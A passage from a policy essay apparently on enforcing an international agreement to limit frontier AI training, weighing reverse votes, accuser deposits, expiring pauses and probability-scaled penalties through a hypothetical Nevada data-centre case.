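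A confirmed violation could lead to the larger penalty unless ten of the 15 members voted to stop it within ten days. Based on the voting figures above, 97% of true findings would stand, so about 79% of real violations would end in the penalty. Between 10% and 87% of false findings would also stand, depending on how many members abstained. That would mean one wrongful penalty every 84 years at best and every ten years at worst. The worse figure is more realistic, since members would believe a mistaken inspector more readily than a hostile government.

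The reverse vote also gives the accused ten days to pressure the other members. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, claims that China has long used its power to keep trading partners from enforcing agreements against it. The United States could use market access and security guarantees in the same way. A secret ballot would make threats less effective, but citizens could not then hold their governments to account for the vote.

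Complaints would still be necessary for sites without meters, and the parties could make baseless ones expensive. An accuser could deposit the $13.4 million before a pause starts and lose it if the accusation is baseless. That sum would mean little to Washington or Beijing but a good deal to a small country, so it would deter small countries when the great powers are the ones that need deterring. Doubling the deposit after each baseless complaint would bring the fifth deposit to about $215 million, which is still cheap for delaying a rival. Suspending the accuser's right to complain would deter a great power more.

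Someone would also have to decide which complaints were baseless. An accusation that inspectors fail to confirm may still be true, since in the example they miss one real violation in ten. If every unconfirmed accusation cost the accuser its deposit, an accuser could lose its money for correctly reporting a well-hidden violation. The accuser should therefore lose the deposit only if it invented evidence or ignored obvious facts, but either would be hard to prove without access to its intelligence.

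Automatic expiry would limit the damage of a wrongful measure, because nobody would have to agree to lift it. The restored sanctions on Iran, by contrast, stay in place until the Security Council agrees to lift them. But a guilty country could wait for the measure to expire. If the Nevada pause ended after seven days and the larger penalty took effect on day 38, training could resume for the 28 days in between. The run would be 56% complete at the shutdown, compared with 66% without any pause. The agreement could let the inspectors extend the pause a week at a time, and not count days when the operator refused them access. They could then keep a site closed for months without a finding, so the members would need a way to overrule them.

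The agreement may expire. Finke notes that a fixed end date is easy to verify, but that developers who expect no renewal can use the final months to prepare to start again. Any penalty still running on that date would lapse unless the parties had agreed otherwise. Finke also recommends letting a state withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builder has taken to complete a frontier data centre. The 38-day procedure would fit within that period, but if a dispute took as long as the OPCW's over Syria, the accused state could leave before the penalty began.

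The parties could also scale the penalty to the certainty of the evidence. If a proven violation cost a country 100,000 chips from its next deliveries, evidence that inspectors considered 20% likely to show a violation would cost it 20,000. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter a state from committing a series of ambiguous violations that together add up to a serious one. Suppose inspectors find five independent cases, each 20% likely to be real. The chance that at least one is real is

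1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

but under a rule that requires near-certainty in each case, the country would never face a penalty.

Innocent countries would regularly face partial penalties under this system, and an accuser could profit from weak evidence. A violator could keep its activities ambiguous and accept a fifth of the full penalty. Whoever estimated the probability would also have more power than most voters, because raising it from 20% to 60% would triple the penalty. Scaling also works poorly for shutdowns, since switching off a fifth of the Nevada chips would only lengthen the remaining 63 days of training to 79.

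In a two-party agreement, the reverse vote at the end of this sequence would give the accuser the final decision, so the parties would have to leave it out. The inspectors' finding would then trigger the larger penalty directly. Washington and Beijing could keep the pause, the deposits and the expiry dates, but they would have to accept that a body neither controlled could shut down their data centres.
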